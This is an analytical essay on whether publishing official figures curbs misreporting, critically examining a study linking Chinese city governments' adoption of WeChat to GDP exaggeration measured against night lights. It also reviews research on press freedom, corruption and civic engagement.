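GDP figures have no good equivalent, because nothing in a city stops working when its published output is 5% too high. The closest is probably tax revenue, since inventing tax receipts cost a city money, though some regions did it anyway.

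When people can't check a figure, the benefit of lying about it depends on how readily they believe it. Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, compared official growth with growth in night lights in 132 countries from 1992 to 2008. In democracies, an overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people intending to vote for the government. They found no such pattern in autocracies. People were also more easily misled in countries where they trusted one another more.

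Lying may not fully explain these results. If an economy grows in ways that produce little light, its official growth will look exaggerated and its voters will have good reason to be pleased. Still, the study shows how publication could backfire, because the voters who are supposed to punish a false figure may reward it instead.

### From available information to punishment

In *Transparency and Corruption*, Lindstedt and Naurin (2005) distinguished three steps from information to punishment that people often conflate. In their terms, transparency means that information is available to anyone who looks for it. Publicity means that a wide audience has received the information and taken it in. Accountability means that somebody imposes a penalty for what the information reveals. An official can put every document online and still have nothing to fear if nobody reads them, or if those who do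 have no power.

They tested this with data on 107 countries. Press freedom stood for transparency, education for the public's capacity to absorb information, and free elections for the means of punishment. They put each measure, including surveys of perceived corruption, on a scale from 0 to 10. After accounting for income and the rule of law, they estimated that

effect of one more point of press freedom on corruption = 0.15 − 0.08 × electoral democracy.

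In a country with a score of 10 for electoral democracy, an extra point of press freedom went with 0.65 points less corruption. In a country with a score of zero, it went with 0.15 points more, though this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The benefit was clear only above a democracy score of about 6. With education in place of electoral democracy, it was clear above an education score of about 4.

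Earlier researchers had calculated that Nigeria would reduce its corruption to Belgium's level if it had Norway's press freedom. Lindstedt and Naurin allowed for Nigeria's weak elections and predicted that its corruption would fall only to Albania's level. In their ranking, that would move Nigeria from 108th to 81st, rather than to 26th. Even this estimate was so uncertain that they could not be confident Nigeria would move at all.

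When Lindstedt and Naurin included education and elections together, the role of education persisted, but that of elections weakened and was no longer statistically significant. In highly educated countries, press freedom was associated with less corruption even under authoritarian governments. This matters for Chinese cities, whose residents cannot vote a mayor out. However, education is an awkward stand-in for publicity. In the same data, more education was associated with more corruption overall, which Lindstedt and Naurin could not explain.

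*The Impact of Democracy and Press Freedom on Corruption* (2012) supports the general argument with data on up to 175 countries, some of it covering 1996 to 2010. Elections limited corruption only where the press had some freedom, and press freedom limited it only where there was some democracy.

The evidence on false statistics is less encouraging than the evidence on corruption. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, compared GDP with night lights in 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. They found no link between manipulation and either press freedom or the independence of the statistics office. They didn't present their results as causal, and testing press freedom by itself could miss an effect that appears only in combination with something else. They found less manipulation in countries that were more open to trade, which they had expected partly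 because outsiders can more easily reconstruct an open economy's figures. A free press may do little to prevent false GDP figures if journalists can't check them.

### A small model of the trade-off

A simple model can show how these forces combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a reporter chooses how much to exaggerate a figure, m, in per cent. These are the other quantities:

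- a is the size of the audience, and s is the share of it that scrutinises the figure.
- q is the figure's verifiability, as a probability from 0 to 1.
- F is the penalty for each successful challenge, per point of exaggeration.
- b₀ is the gain from each point of exaggeration without any audience, such as a mayor's better chance of promotion.
- b₁ is the extra gain per point for each unit of audience.
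- c is how quickly falsifying gets harder as the exaggeration grows. The total cost is ½cm², the same form as in Ni and Jiang's model of competing officials.

The reporter keeps exaggerating until one more point would cost as much as it gains. That happens when b₀ + b₁a = asqF + cm, which gives

m = (b₀ + b₁a − asqF) / c.

If the result is negative, the reporter simply publishes the truth. Each extra unit of audience changes the exaggeration by (b₁ − sqF)/c. A larger audience therefore reduces exaggeration only if

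s > b₁ / (qF).

Let b₁ = 1, q = 0.1 and F = 50. The threshold is 1/(0.1 × 50) = 0.2, so publication helps only if more than a fifth of the audience scrutinises the figure. If the figure is ten times harder to disprove, with q = 0.01, the threshold is 2, so publication wouldn't help even if the whole audience scrutinised it.

With b₀ = 10 and c = 5, comparing no audience with an audience of 10 units shows the effect on the figure itself.

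| Share who scrutinise (s) | Verifiability (q) | Exaggeration with no audience | Exaggeration with an audience of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 2% | 1% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 2% | 3% |

When only 10% of the audience scrutinises a figure, publishing it makes the lie bigger, because the people it impresses outweigh the few who check. The same policy could therefore have opposite effects in different cities, as Wang and colleagues reported for WeChat.

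In the last row, everyone scrutinises the figure, but exaggeration still rises to 3%, as it does when a tenth of the audience checks a more verifiable claim. With these numbers, a claim with q of 0.02 or less is too hard to disprove for publication to help, however many people scrutinise it. A harsher penalty could lower that threshold, but only until the penalty reaches its maximum, and no penalty helps if q is zero.

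The threshold doesn't depend on b₀ or c. If superiors stopped promoting mayors for growth, b₀ would fall and mayors would exaggerate less, but publication would still push exaggeration in the same direction as before. A city above the threshold may also exaggerate more than a city below it because its mayor has more to gain.

### Where the model could mislead

The model links punishment to the public, but a Chinese mayor's career depends on superiors, and Nian's model of misreporting centers on promotion by them. Residents can complain, but superiors have to act. If high reported growth also makes the superiors look good, they may ignore the complaint, and F will be small however angry the residents are. Superiors who want accurate figures can send auditors without publishing anything. An audit that doesn't depend on the audience works like a cut in b₀, so it reduces exaggeration but does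 not change the threshold. Such audits could be more effective if auditors used residents' complaints to decide where to look.

It is also doubtful that a fixed share of the audience scrutinises a figure, since seeing it may make people interested in it. Suppose 10% of the audience scrutinises at first and the share rises by one percentage point with each unit of audience. With q back at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, exaggeration rises from 2% to 2.25% as the audience reaches 5 units, then falls to 2% at 10 units and 1.25% at 15. Publication would eventually reduce exaggeration without anyone recruiting scrutinisers beforehand, but a researcher who stopped measuring before the audience reached 10 units would conclude that it had done harm.

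The evidence on whether people respond this way is mixed. *To Know Is To Act?* (Schnell, 2023) reviewed research from several disciplines and found that people respond when they learn of corruption, even where it is common and institutions are weak. *Seeing the State*, a 2010 working paper, linked transparency in corrupt countries to lower trust but more civic engagement. A later article, *Indignation or Resignation*, appears to have found that people withdraw from public life instead. If they do, s falls as disclosure spreads and the outlook is worse than in the table.

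Verifiability may not be fixed either, because the reporter often decides what outsiders get to see. *Editorial control* (2022), a book chapter on people who used open information to fight corruption, says the records they needed were often missing, and attributes this largely to the control that the organisations under scrutiny had over what they released. A reporter can also switch to a kind of misreporting that is harder to prove. An inspector can check whether a factory exists, but a flattering statistical method may be defensible. Stricter checks on invented output could therefore lead officials to rely more on choosing flattering methods.

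The penalty might not be proportional to the lie. If an official loses the same job for a small exaggeration as for a large one, small exaggerations stop being worthwhile first, so publication could make lies rarer but larger on average. González's *Does transparency reduce political corruption?* finds a similar pattern for bribery, though for a different reason. In the model, better monitoring makes corruption less common but raises the average bribe, because the person paying has to bid more aggressively.

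Another assumption of the model is that the reporter must publish. A city ordered to publish may have no choice, but a company that fears scrutiny can withhold a bad result. Its silence would count against it if readers assumed the worst, as they do in the unravelling argument, but the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many would not.

Finally, the formula treats every error as deliberate. If two bureaus both count the same factory in good faith, the threat of punishment gives them no reason to change anything. Scrutiny can still help if someone notices the overlap and the bureaus correct it. A heavy penalty may even do harm here, because a bureau that expects to be punished for admitting a mistake has a reason to defend it.

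## What happened when Chinese cities published GDP figures on social media?

If the model is right, a larger audience should make city governments exaggerate their GDP figures less where enough residents scrutinise them, and exaggerate more where few do. China's adoption of WeChat comes close to a test of this, because hundreds of city governments gained a larger audience at different times, and their residents differed greatly from city to city.

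Cities had already published their GDP figures in newspapers, on official websites and in statistical yearbooks, but these gave residents little opportunity to discuss them. WeChat brought the figures to many more people and made it easier to respond. Wang and colleagues therefore studied what happened when public figures became much more visible, rather than when secret figures were revealed.

### How city governments came to use WeChat

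Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) write in *Social Media Can Reduce Misinformation When Public Scrutiny is High*, the first version of the study, that in 2011 the central government began ordering cities to use platforms such as WeChat. Official documents suggest that the change came more slowly and with less pressure. WeChat did not introduce official accounts, which let organisations publish articles to subscribers, until August 2012. In October 2013 the State Council's General Office (国务院办公厅, 2013) told governments to "actively explore" using WeChat and Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, to release information. Sun and An (2013), in *Changes promise 'facts, not cliches'*, described the same guideline as a requirement, but for ministries and provincial governments.

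Wang and colleagues attribute the order to publish on WeChat to later guidelines, from December 2018. According to the State Council's summary (2018), government accounts were to be authoritative sources of official information, and the General Office would monitor them. Inspections every six months came only in April 2019, according to China Daily's *New rules on inspecting, assessing government websites and new media outlets* (2019). For most of the years in the study, then, cities seem to have faced growing pressure to join but no common deadline.

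Government accounts multiplied anyway. Firstpost's *China bolsters government presence on WeChat* reports 3,600 on WeChat at the end of 2013 and nearly 6,000 three months later, about 30% of them belonging to the police and other public security bodies. *China tells government run social media accounts stop buying fake followers* (Teng, 2018) reports that government offices had 178,700 accounts across WeChat, Weibo and other platforms by December 2018. As its title indicates, some of these accounts had bought fake followers.

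Because cities joined at different times, researchers can compare those that had joined with those that had not. But the timing probably wasn't random, which makes the comparison less reliable. Zeng (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Innovation and Diffusion of Official WeChat Use*, examined 121 county-level governments in Guangdong province. The strongest influences on WeChat adoption were pressure from superiors, competition with other governments and learning from them, but governments that faced more local protests were also more likely to adopt it. People who protest may also be readier to question official figures, so adoption and scrutiny could have had a common cause.

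### Measuring exaggeration and engagement

The revised study, from November 2026, covers 292 cities from 2011 to 2019. It has 2,524 observations, each for one city in one year, and the city had an official WeChat account in 44% of them. The first version had 296 cities and 2,586 observations. Its largest city population was 34 million, compared with 15 million in the revision, so the revision probably leaves out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, which rank as provinces.

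Wang and colleagues measure misreporting by comparing a city's published GDP with its night lights:

misreporting = ln(reported GDP) / ln(night lights)

Suppose a city's ln(night lights) is 10 and its ln(reported GDP) is 7.1. The ratio is 0.71, the sample average. If the statistics bureau then adds 10% to reported GDP, ln(reported GDP) rises by about 0.095 and the ratio rises to about 0.72. A high ratio may only mean that a city's industries need little light, so the useful measure is how a city's ratio changes over time.

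As a check, Wang and colleagues looked at two places where the authorities had exposed falsification. As expected, the ratio rose in both, by an average of 0.0246 in Liaoning after 2010, when Wang Min was the province's party secretary, and by 0.0115 in the city of Zhenjiang from 2012, when Zhang Jinghua took over there. But these are only two cases, and the researchers do not report how the ratio changed elsewhere in the same years.

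Their civic engagement index combines two counts per resident: administrative lawsuits, in which people or organisations challenge a government decision in court, and comments that residents leave on government message boards. The researchers put both counts on a common scale and combine them by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. With only two measures that tend to rise together, this amounts to adding them with equal weight. An index value of 0 is average, and +1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it.

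The first version called this index "public scrutiny". "Civic engagement" is a better name, because neither part of the index has to involve GDP. For example, a farmer who sues over seized land raises a city's score. Wang and colleagues now describe the index as a measure of how likely official claims are to attract attention and questions in a city, and say it does not directly measure residents' ability to verify GDP. About 81% of its variation is between cities, so it mostly captures lasting differences in how people deal with their local government.

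### Comparing each city with itself

The basic equation is:

misreporting(i,t) = β₁ × disclosure(i,t) + θ × controls(i,t) + city effect(i) + year effect(t) + error(i,t)

Here i is the city and t is the year. Disclosure is either an indicator (1 if the city has a WeChat account, 0 if not) or a measure of how many economic articles the city posts. As in the equations for night lights, the city effect removes lasting differences between cities and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The equation then compares the change in a city's ratio after it adopts WeChat with the change in other cities' ratios at the same time.

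Suppose one city joins WeChat and its ratio falls from 0.720 to 0.712, while the ratio in a city that hasn't joined falls from 0.700 to 0.697. The first fell by 0.008 and the second by 0.003, so the estimated effect of joining is −0.005. The actual calculation compares all the cities at once and controls for changes in population, industry, retail sales and local leadership. It also controls for GDP per head, which is a problem because GDP per head is calculated from the reported GDP figures that may be inaccurate.

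The timing helps a little, because a city publishes its GDP for a year early in the next one, after the year's WeChat posts that might influence the figure.

### A small average fall

On average, the ratio fell by 0.00486 after a city adopted WeChat. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value, is 0.00262. The estimate is just under 1.9 standard errors from zero, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two.

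The table shows how the main estimates changed between versions, with standard errors in brackets. It includes a check that leaves out 2017, when nearly all cities' yearbooks gave GDP by district and the researchers had to add up the district figures.

| Estimate | First version | Revision | Revision without 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after adopting WeChat | −0.00551 (0.00266) | −0.00486 (0.00262) | −0.00579 (0.00255) |
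| Further change for each extra point of engagement | −0.00828 (0.00174) | −0.00824 (0.00191) | −0.00613 (0.00146) |

The average effect is small as well as uncertain. A change of 0.00486 is about 7% of the ratio's standard deviation across the sample. The first version treated its estimate as a fall of 0.55 percentage points in exaggeration, but a change in a ratio of logarithms does not convert so simply into a percentage of GDP.

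Wang and colleagues also subtracted each city's rank in reported GDP from its rank in brightness, a measure that does not depend on logarithms. A city that is 100th in brightness and 90th in GDP scores 10, which suggests exaggeration. After cities adopted WeChat, this score fell by an average of 2.7 places, with a standard error of 2.2. The fall is again in the expected direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to add much evidence.

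The model predicts an average effect close to zero if publication helps in some cities and backfires in others. So the average matters less than the differences in what governments posted and who was reading.

### Posts with figures and posts without

The researchers collected every article that the city governments published on their official accounts and searched them for a broad list of economic keywords, including "GDP", "investment", "salary", "insurance" and "welfare". They then read the matching articles and separated those containing specific economic data from those without.

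Two posts by the Zhengzhou government, both from after the study period, illustrate the difference. In October 2023 it announced that the city's GDP for the first three quarters was 1,043.59 billion yuan, up 6.5%, and gave separate figures for farming, industry and services. A year later it reported on a meeting about the economy at which officials resolved to work hard and go all out. Only the first post makes claims that residents can dispute. Those who know that the local factories are idle, for example, can question the growth figure.

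When Wang and colleagues included both kinds of post in the same equation, more posts with data were associated with less misreporting, and more posts without data with more. In the revised analysis, which excludes 2017, the coefficients were −0.00592 (0.00177) for posts with data and +0.00427 (0.00162) for posts without. The first version's results for all years were similar, at −0.00644 (0.00185) and +0.00528 (0.00171). The equation uses the logarithm of the number of posts, so in the revised analysis doubling a city's posts with data goes with a ratio about 0.004 lower, and doubling its posts without data goes with one about 0.003 higher. Doubling both goes with a ratio only about 0.001 lower.

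This pattern counts against one rival explanation, that well-run governments both used WeChat more and exaggerated less. If that were right, posts should be associated with greater accuracy whether or not they contained data.

The evidence that posts without data do harm is weaker. Governments that post a lot probably post both kinds, which makes their effects hard to separate and tends to produce large estimates with opposite signs. On the ranking measure, posts without data were still associated with more exaggeration, but the estimate was not statistically significant. When the researchers included both kinds of post, the ordinary estimate for posts with data was not significant on that measure either, although it became significant when they used neighbouring cities' posts as an instrumental variable (explained below). The finding for posts with data is more robust because it also appears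 when the equation includes only those posts.

### Where the effect changes direction

To see whether WeChat had different effects in different cities, the researchers added two terms to the equation:

misreporting(i,t) = β₁ × disclosure(i,t) + β₂ × engagement(i,t) + β₃ × disclosure(i,t) × engagement(i,t) + the other terms as before

The coefficient β₃ is the interaction effect. It came out at −0.00824, with a standard error of 0.00191, more than four standard errors from zero and far firmer than the average effect. The coefficient β₁ was −0.00473. For a city with engagement index z,

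effect of adopting WeChat = −0.00473 − 0.00824z.

In a city with average engagement (z = 0), the ratio falls by about 0.005. At z = +1, it falls by 0.00473 + 0.00824, or about 0.013. At z = −1, the second term changes sign and the ratio rises by 0.00824 − 0.00473, or about 0.0035. The two terms cancel at z = −0.00473/0.00824, or about −0.57. Below that level, which corresponds to the threshold in the model, adopting WeChat was associated with more exaggeration.

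A city can therefore be somewhat less engaged than average and still see an improvement. The first version reported that WeChat was associated with more misreporting wherever scrutiny was below average, but in its own estimates the association changed direction at about −0.64. If the index followed a bell curve, about 28% of city-years would be below −0.57. The real share could be quite different, because the index has extreme values, from 9.6 standard deviations below average to 5.2 above.

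Extreme values can also distort a linear estimate, so Wang and colleagues divided the city-years into four equal groups by engagement and estimated WeChat's effect in each. WeChat was associated with more exaggeration when engagement was low, and its effect became steadily more negative as engagement rose. The result therefore does not depend on a few unusual cities or on the assumption that the effect is linear.

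Still, the evidence that WeChat reduced exaggeration in engaged cities is stronger than the evidence that it increased exaggeration elsewhere. If the errors in the two coefficients are unrelated, the combined effect at z = +1 or z = −1 has a standard error of roughly 0.003. The fall of 0.013 at z = +1 is then about four standard errors from zero, but the rise of 0.0035 at z = −1 is only about one. Leaving out 2017 further weakens the evidence for an increase. The effect then changes sign at about z = −0.92, and the rise at z = −1 shrinks to 0.0005. The equation then implies that publishing on WeChat appreciably increased exaggeration only in cities with still lower engagement.

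In the first version, a rise in engagement went with a rise in misreporting among cities without WeChat (β₂ = +0.0122). With WeChat, the association was weaker but still positive, at 0.0039 (0.0122 − 0.00828). Misreporting may have been driving engagement, if residents complain more when their officials' claims become harder to believe. The study shows that engaged cities' figures improved more after the government joined WeChat, but not that those cities had the most honest figures.

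### Separating cause from coincidence

If a city government joined WeChat in the same year that a more honest mayor took office, the mayor rather than WeChat could be the reason for the better figures. Wang and colleagues therefore use instrumental variables, which are outside sources of variation that help separate cause from association.

Their instrument for a city's WeChat use is the average use among the other cities in its province that year. If most of a city's neighbours join, provincial pressure and imitation make it more likely to join too, whoever its mayor is. The researchers predict each city's WeChat use from its neighbours' use, then estimate how misreporting changes with the predicted use. This works only if the neighbours' WeChat use has no other connection with the city's GDP figure. A provincial campaign against false statistics would break that assumption.

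With this instrument, the estimated effect of adoption in the revised analysis, which excludes 2017, is −0.0332 (0.00787), nearly six times the ordinary estimate for the same years.

The revision adds a historical instrument for civic engagement. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, candidates who passed the highest imperial examination became *jinshi*, and some places produced many more of them than others. Wang and colleagues treat a high density of *jinshi* as a sign of a long tradition of political participation. They multiply that density by the number of senior officials under investigation across China each year, and adjust for the city's population. They reason that prominent corruption cases in a given year stir up residents more in places with that tradition. The first version relied instead on the argument that local civic culture changes slowly and is little affected by what officials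 do with their statistics.

The interaction also needs an instrument, so the researchers use the product of the other two instruments. They assume that this product, like the two instruments themselves, is related to misreporting only through WeChat use and engagement.

Another problem is that cities joined at different times, so an ordinary regression sometimes uses cities that joined early as a comparison for cities that joined later. If an early city's figures are still improving three years after it joined, a late city that improves at the same pace will appear to have gained nothing. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna that compares new joiners only with cities that have not yet joined.

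Wang and colleagues found no systematic difference before adoption between cities with above-median engagement and the others. After adoption, misreporting fell in the cities with above-median engagement and rose in the others. This makes it less likely that the cities that joined were already improving. However, the researchers don't report results excluding 2017 for this analysis or the one with four groups.

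Finally, the researchers looked at a statistic that WeChat should not have affected. Chinese cities also deliberately underreport their sulphur dioxide emissions, but the central government required them to publish only economic information on WeChat, not emissions. If more honest governments were more likely to adopt WeChat, the cities that adopted it should also have reported pollution more accurately. The researchers compared official emissions with satellite measurements and found no statistically significant change.

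That result is weaker support than it sounds. In the analysis without 2017, adoption was associated with a fall of 0.273 (standard error 0.260) in the measure of falsified emissions. That is about 13% of the measure's standard deviation, while the fall in GDP misreporting for the same years is about 9% of its own. The pollution estimate is therefore in the same direction and no smaller, but much less precise. Using neighbouring cities as an instrument brought the estimate closer to zero, at −0.0907 (0.0727), which makes the test somewhat more convincing.

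### Risk in one city, promotion in another

Wang and colleagues think WeChat changed what officials could expect after publishing a false figure. In an engaged city, more people see the figure, compare it with what they know and complain if it seems wrong. Officials who foresee this have a reason to exaggerate less, so WeChat can reduce exaggeration without anyone being caught.

Residents can become suspicious without understanding national accounting. The first version lists signs they might notice, including stagnant incomes, high unemployment, half-empty industrial parks and a weak property market in a supposedly booming city. These signs cannot prove that GDP is 5% too high, but they may prompt residents to report their suspicions to a higher authority that can inspect the books. NBS enforcement officials rely on such reports for leads.

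The study's most direct sign of this process is that complaints from Liaoning residents about discrepancies in official data rose after the province's first city joined WeChat in 2013. Unlike the engagement index, these complaints show people questioning the data. But Wang and colleagues do not trace any of them to an investigation or a corrected figure. Their explanation depends on officials having feared that complaints would have consequences, and the study provides no direct evidence that they did.

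The first version suggests that officials in less engaged cities use their social media accounts to advertise inflated figures, hoping to attract investors and new residents and to win promotion, with little risk that anyone will object. It lists parts of Shandong among the places where people defer more to government. Shandong later cut its GDP figure, which fits this explanation, but a single province could fit for many other reasons.

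Apart from the change of direction itself, the main support for this side of the argument is that posts without data, which look like promotion, are associated with more misreporting. But posts with data can be promotion too. Zhengzhou's announcement opened with its 6.5% growth, and a reader with no reason to doubt a precise number would probably find it more impressive than a promise to work hard. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether investors, migrants or superiors believed what they read on WeChat, so we can only guess how much officials stood to gain from the larger audience.

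## Does the Chinese study show that scrutiny must come first?

In the abstract of the revised study, Wang and colleagues write that WeChat reduces GDP misreporting "only" when civic engagement is high. For this finding to show that scrutiny must exist before disclosure can do any good, four things must be true. The ratio of GDP to night lights must track exaggeration, and the engagement index must track scrutiny. Engagement must be the reason WeChat worked better in some cities, rather than wealth, education or something else that engaged cities share. It must also matter that the engagement was there first.

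### What the estimates mean in yuan

Wang and colleagues read the average change of −0.00486 as a fall of 0.49 percentage points in exaggeration. But a change in this ratio is not a percentage of GDP. For a city whose brightness stays the same, the conversion is

change in ln(reported GDP) = change in the ratio × ln(night lights).

The researchers don't make this conversion or give an average for ln(night lights), so suppose again that it is 10. At the average ratio of 0.71, ln(reported GDP) is 7.1. If they measured GDP in units of 100 million yuan, that is about 121 billion yuan, a believable figure for a Chinese city. A fall of 0.00486 in the ratio lowers ln(reported GDP) by 0.0486, so reported GDP falls by about 4.7%, or nearly 6 billion yuan. That is roughly ten times the effect that Wang and colleagues state. Their figure would be right if ln(night lights) were 1, but the city's reported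 GDP would then be only about 200 million yuan.

They also write that 1% more GDP-related posts goes with a fall of 0.12 percentage points. But the coefficient, −0.00121, is for an increase of one unit in the logarithm of posts, or about 2.7 times as many posts. A 1% increase is only about 0.01 units, so the ratio falls by 0.0000121. Even by the researchers' own conversion, that is 0.0012 percentage points, a hundredth of what they report. In the example city, the fall is 0.012% of GDP, or about 15 million yuan.

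Neither slip affects whether the estimates are statistically significant, but the first makes the result look more modest than it is. Wang and colleagues compare their 0.49 points with an average exaggeration of 2.3 points, so WeChat seems to have removed about a fifth of it. A fall of 4.7% would be twice the average exaggeration.

The 2.3-point figure may be the one that is wrong. Wang and colleagues explain in the first version that they fitted a curve with three terms to ten yearly observations of China's national GDP and brightness, then used it to predict each city's GDP. National GDP is a reasonable standard because the NBS uses its own surveys and samples to improve on the regions' figures (BOFIT, 2017). But the curve's estimates of national GDP are off by 4.03% on average, more than the exaggeration it is supposed to detect. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve only to give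 an approximate scale, but it is hardly precise enough even for that.

### How an honest city can seem to improve

The ratio can also change when nobody exaggerates. Suppose the example city reports its GDP accurately and becomes 10% brighter while its true GDP grows by 3%, as it would if β were 0.3 in the night-lights equation. Its ratio falls by about 0.0038, more than three-quarters of the estimated WeChat effect. GDP would have to grow by about 7% for the ratio to stay at 0.71.

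The year effects remove any brightening that all cities share. But if the cities that joined WeChat were also brightening faster than the rest, perhaps because they were building new districts, they would seem to become more honest. If engaged cities brightened most, this could also produce the interaction effect.

The choice of unit also affects how much the ratio changes. If the researchers had measured GDP in units of 10,000 yuan, the same honestly reported growth would lower the ratio by about 0.0125, while a 10% exaggeration would still raise it by only 0.0095.

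Wang and colleagues cite Martinez for their method, and the first version of their paper calls the ratio "elasticity-based". But the ratio compares levels, whereas an elasticity compares percentage changes. Martinez's equation estimates from the data how much GDP rises when light does. The same approach would work for Chinese cities, with added terms for WeChat and engagement, and anyone could try it because Wang and colleagues have made their data and code public.

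Their best defence is a measure that compares each city's rank in GDP with its rank in brightness, and so doesn't depend on logarithms or units. When 2017 is excluded, cities' scores on this measure fell by an average of 3.7 places after they joined WeChat, with a standard error of 2.0. That is in the right direction, but a city that brightens quickly also climbs the brightness ranking and so seems to improve. More importantly, no published table combines the ranking measure with civic engagement, so the evidence that WeChat's effect changes direction comes entirely from the ratio.

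The questionable control for GDP per head is a smaller problem, because the average and interaction effects were almost the same in the first version, which left that control out.

### Checking the measure against known fraud

Wang and colleagues note that their ratio rose in Liaoning and Zhenjiang, where officials are known to have falsified figures. The Liaoning case is stronger evidence than they suggest. They describe the rise of 0.0246 as 2.46 percentage points, but if ln(night lights) is 10, reported GDP rose by about 28% relative to light, and removing that excess would cut GDP by about 22%. Yang (2017), in *Chinese province's GDP fall hints at extent of past exaggeration*, reported that Liaoning's official GDP fell by 23% in 2016 before adjusting for inflation. Analysts thought most of the fall came from officials correcting old figures, since inflation-adjusted output shrank by only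 2.5%.

The match is probably too good. Hsieh and colleagues put Liaoning's overstatement in 2015 at only 9%, and a different value for ln(night lights) would change the 22%. It is also unclear what Wang and colleagues compared, because they date the rise in Liaoning from 2010 but their main data begin in 2011, and they do not say which earlier years they used.

The rise of 0.0115 in Zhenjiang's ratio converts to about 12% of GDP. The city's former party secretary, Zhang Jinghua, later became deputy party chief of Jiangsu province. Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Sacked for Faking Economic Data* (2022) reports that the Communist Party expelled him over allegations that included bribery and data fabrication. The fabrication allegation supports the direction of the change in the ratio but not its size.

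Two cases of known fraud can show that the ratio rises when officials cheat, but the researchers would need some cities with trustworthy figures to learn how often it rises when officials are honest.

They could also have used a third case, the city of Weihai in Shandong. *一条反常“曲线”牵出一个“大案”* ("An abnormal curve leads to a major case"), a Chinese newspaper article, describes what happened there. Before 2012 Weihai's GDP growth always ranked low in the province. After Sun Shutao became party secretary, the city ranked 7th in 2013, 2nd in 2015, and 3rd in 2016 and 2017. He left in 2018, and in 2019 it ranked 13th. The NBS later confirmed that large industrial firms' figures had been seriously overstated from 2013 to 2017, and several firms said that local departments had interfered with their returns. Weihai's fraud began and ended within the years of the study, so a good measure should rise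 in 2013 and fall after 2017.

The Weihai case also shows how long a false figure can go uncorrected. Investigators were already looking into Sun's conduct in 2023 when someone told them that he might have ordered the falsification. If residents objected in 2013, their objections evidently didn't stop him.

### Engagement is not scrutiny

The civic engagement index counts lawsuits and message-board comments on any subject, so it does not measure how many people examined GDP figures. Wang and colleagues accept this but defend the index as a sign of where people are more likely to question official claims.

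The index's own coefficient does not support that guess, although the guess is reasonable. In the revised study, as in the first version, more engagement goes with more apparent exaggeration, and WeChat only weakens the association, from 0.0125 to about 0.004 per point of engagement.

The coefficient comes from comparing a city's more engaged years with its less engaged ones, so it does not show that engaged cities were less honest than others. False figures may have provoked complaints, or an economic boom could have led both to more land disputes and to GDP growing faster than night-time light. In either case, engagement could still restrain officials in the long run, but the study does not estimate that effect.

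A better index would count only the comments that question official figures. Wang and colleagues have collected such comments for Liaoning. If they did so for every city, they could test whether WeChat worked better where people were disputing the figures.

### Would more engagement have changed the result?

Even if the ratio and the index both measure what they should, WeChat could have worked better in engaged cities for reasons unrelated to engagement. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, imagines an experiment in which researchers train civil servants in randomly chosen towns, and the training helps most in towns with many civil servants per head. The government could use this result to decide where to offer training, but it could not conclude that hiring more civil servants would make the training work better, because those towns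 may differ from the others in many other ways.

Bansak uses the term "causal moderation" only for cases where changing the other factor would change the treatment's effect. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, make the same distinction and leave causal moderation out of the guide because researchers can seldom find a moderating factor that varies as if at random.

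Engaged Chinese cities may well be richer or better educated, or have more private firms whose owners know the local economy. The equation controls for some of these differences, such as GDP per head and the share of industry, but only for their direct association with the ratio. It does not allow WeChat's effect to depend on them. If WeChat had a larger effect in rich cities, and rich cities were more engaged, the difference would appear in the results as an effect of engagement. A simple test would be to add the product of WeChat adoption and income to the equation, but Wang and colleagues do not report this.

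Bansak's method also requires that the treatment not alter the moderating factor. Wang and colleagues measure engagement in every year, including the years after a city joined WeChat. If people read the government's posts and then went to its message board to argue, WeChat itself raised the engagement index. The researchers reply that engagement mostly reflects an environment officials inherited, which makes the problem smaller. Using only each city's engagement from before it joined WeChat would remove the problem.

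Their main answer to all of this is the pair of instrumental variables. The first, WeChat use by other cities in the same province, strongly predicts a city's own use. Its first-stage F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, was 167 in the first version, and the common rule of thumb is at least 10.

The instrument can give misleading results because whole provinces sometimes cleaned up their figures together. In Liaoning, central inspectors condemned the falsification in 2014, a new party secretary arrived in 2015 and the province's GDP fell sharply in 2016. If its cities were joining WeChat in the same years, the correction would look like an effect of WeChat. Mayors of neighbouring cities also compete for promotion, so when one stops inflating growth, the others have less reason to inflate theirs, whether or not their own cities use WeChat.

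The instrument for engagement is more doubtful. It combines the historical density of *jinshi* with the number of senior officials under investigation. Wang and colleagues assume that the investigations affect GDP figures by making residents more engaged, but the investigations must also have frightened officials. If officials in places with a scholarly tradition reacted differently, perhaps because they had better connections or better-educated staff, the estimated effect of civic engagement would include the effect of their fear.

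It is also hard to tell how well this instrument predicts engagement. Wang and colleagues say they judged their instruments by F-statistics, but the table for the interaction effect contains none. The number of observations in that analysis drops from 2,524 to 2,126, and they don't explain why.

With the instruments, the interaction effect is −0.0748, nine times the ordinary estimate, but its standard error is 0.0451, so it is significant only at the 10% level. Taken literally, with ln(night lights) at 10, joining WeChat would cut reported GDP by about 62% in a city one point above average engagement and raise it by about 72% in a city one point below. Even the Binhai New Area's extraordinary revision cut its GDP figure by only 33%, partly through a change in method. No plausible amount of honesty or lying could produce effects this large, which suggests that something is wrong with the estimates,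 so they add very little to the case for causation.

### How firm is the change of direction?

The cities that got worse matter as much as those that improved in judging whether scrutiny must come first. If disclosure merely helps less where people are disengaged, a government could publish everywhere without making any city worse off.

The table shows the engagement level at which WeChat's effect changes direction, according to estimates from both versions of the study. Below that level, joining WeChat is associated with more exaggeration.

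| Estimates | All years | Without 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First version, ordinary | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| First version, with an instrument for WeChat only | −2.59 | −3.29 |
| Revision, ordinary | −0.57 | −0.92 |
| Revision, with instruments for WeChat and engagement | −0.28 | Not reported |

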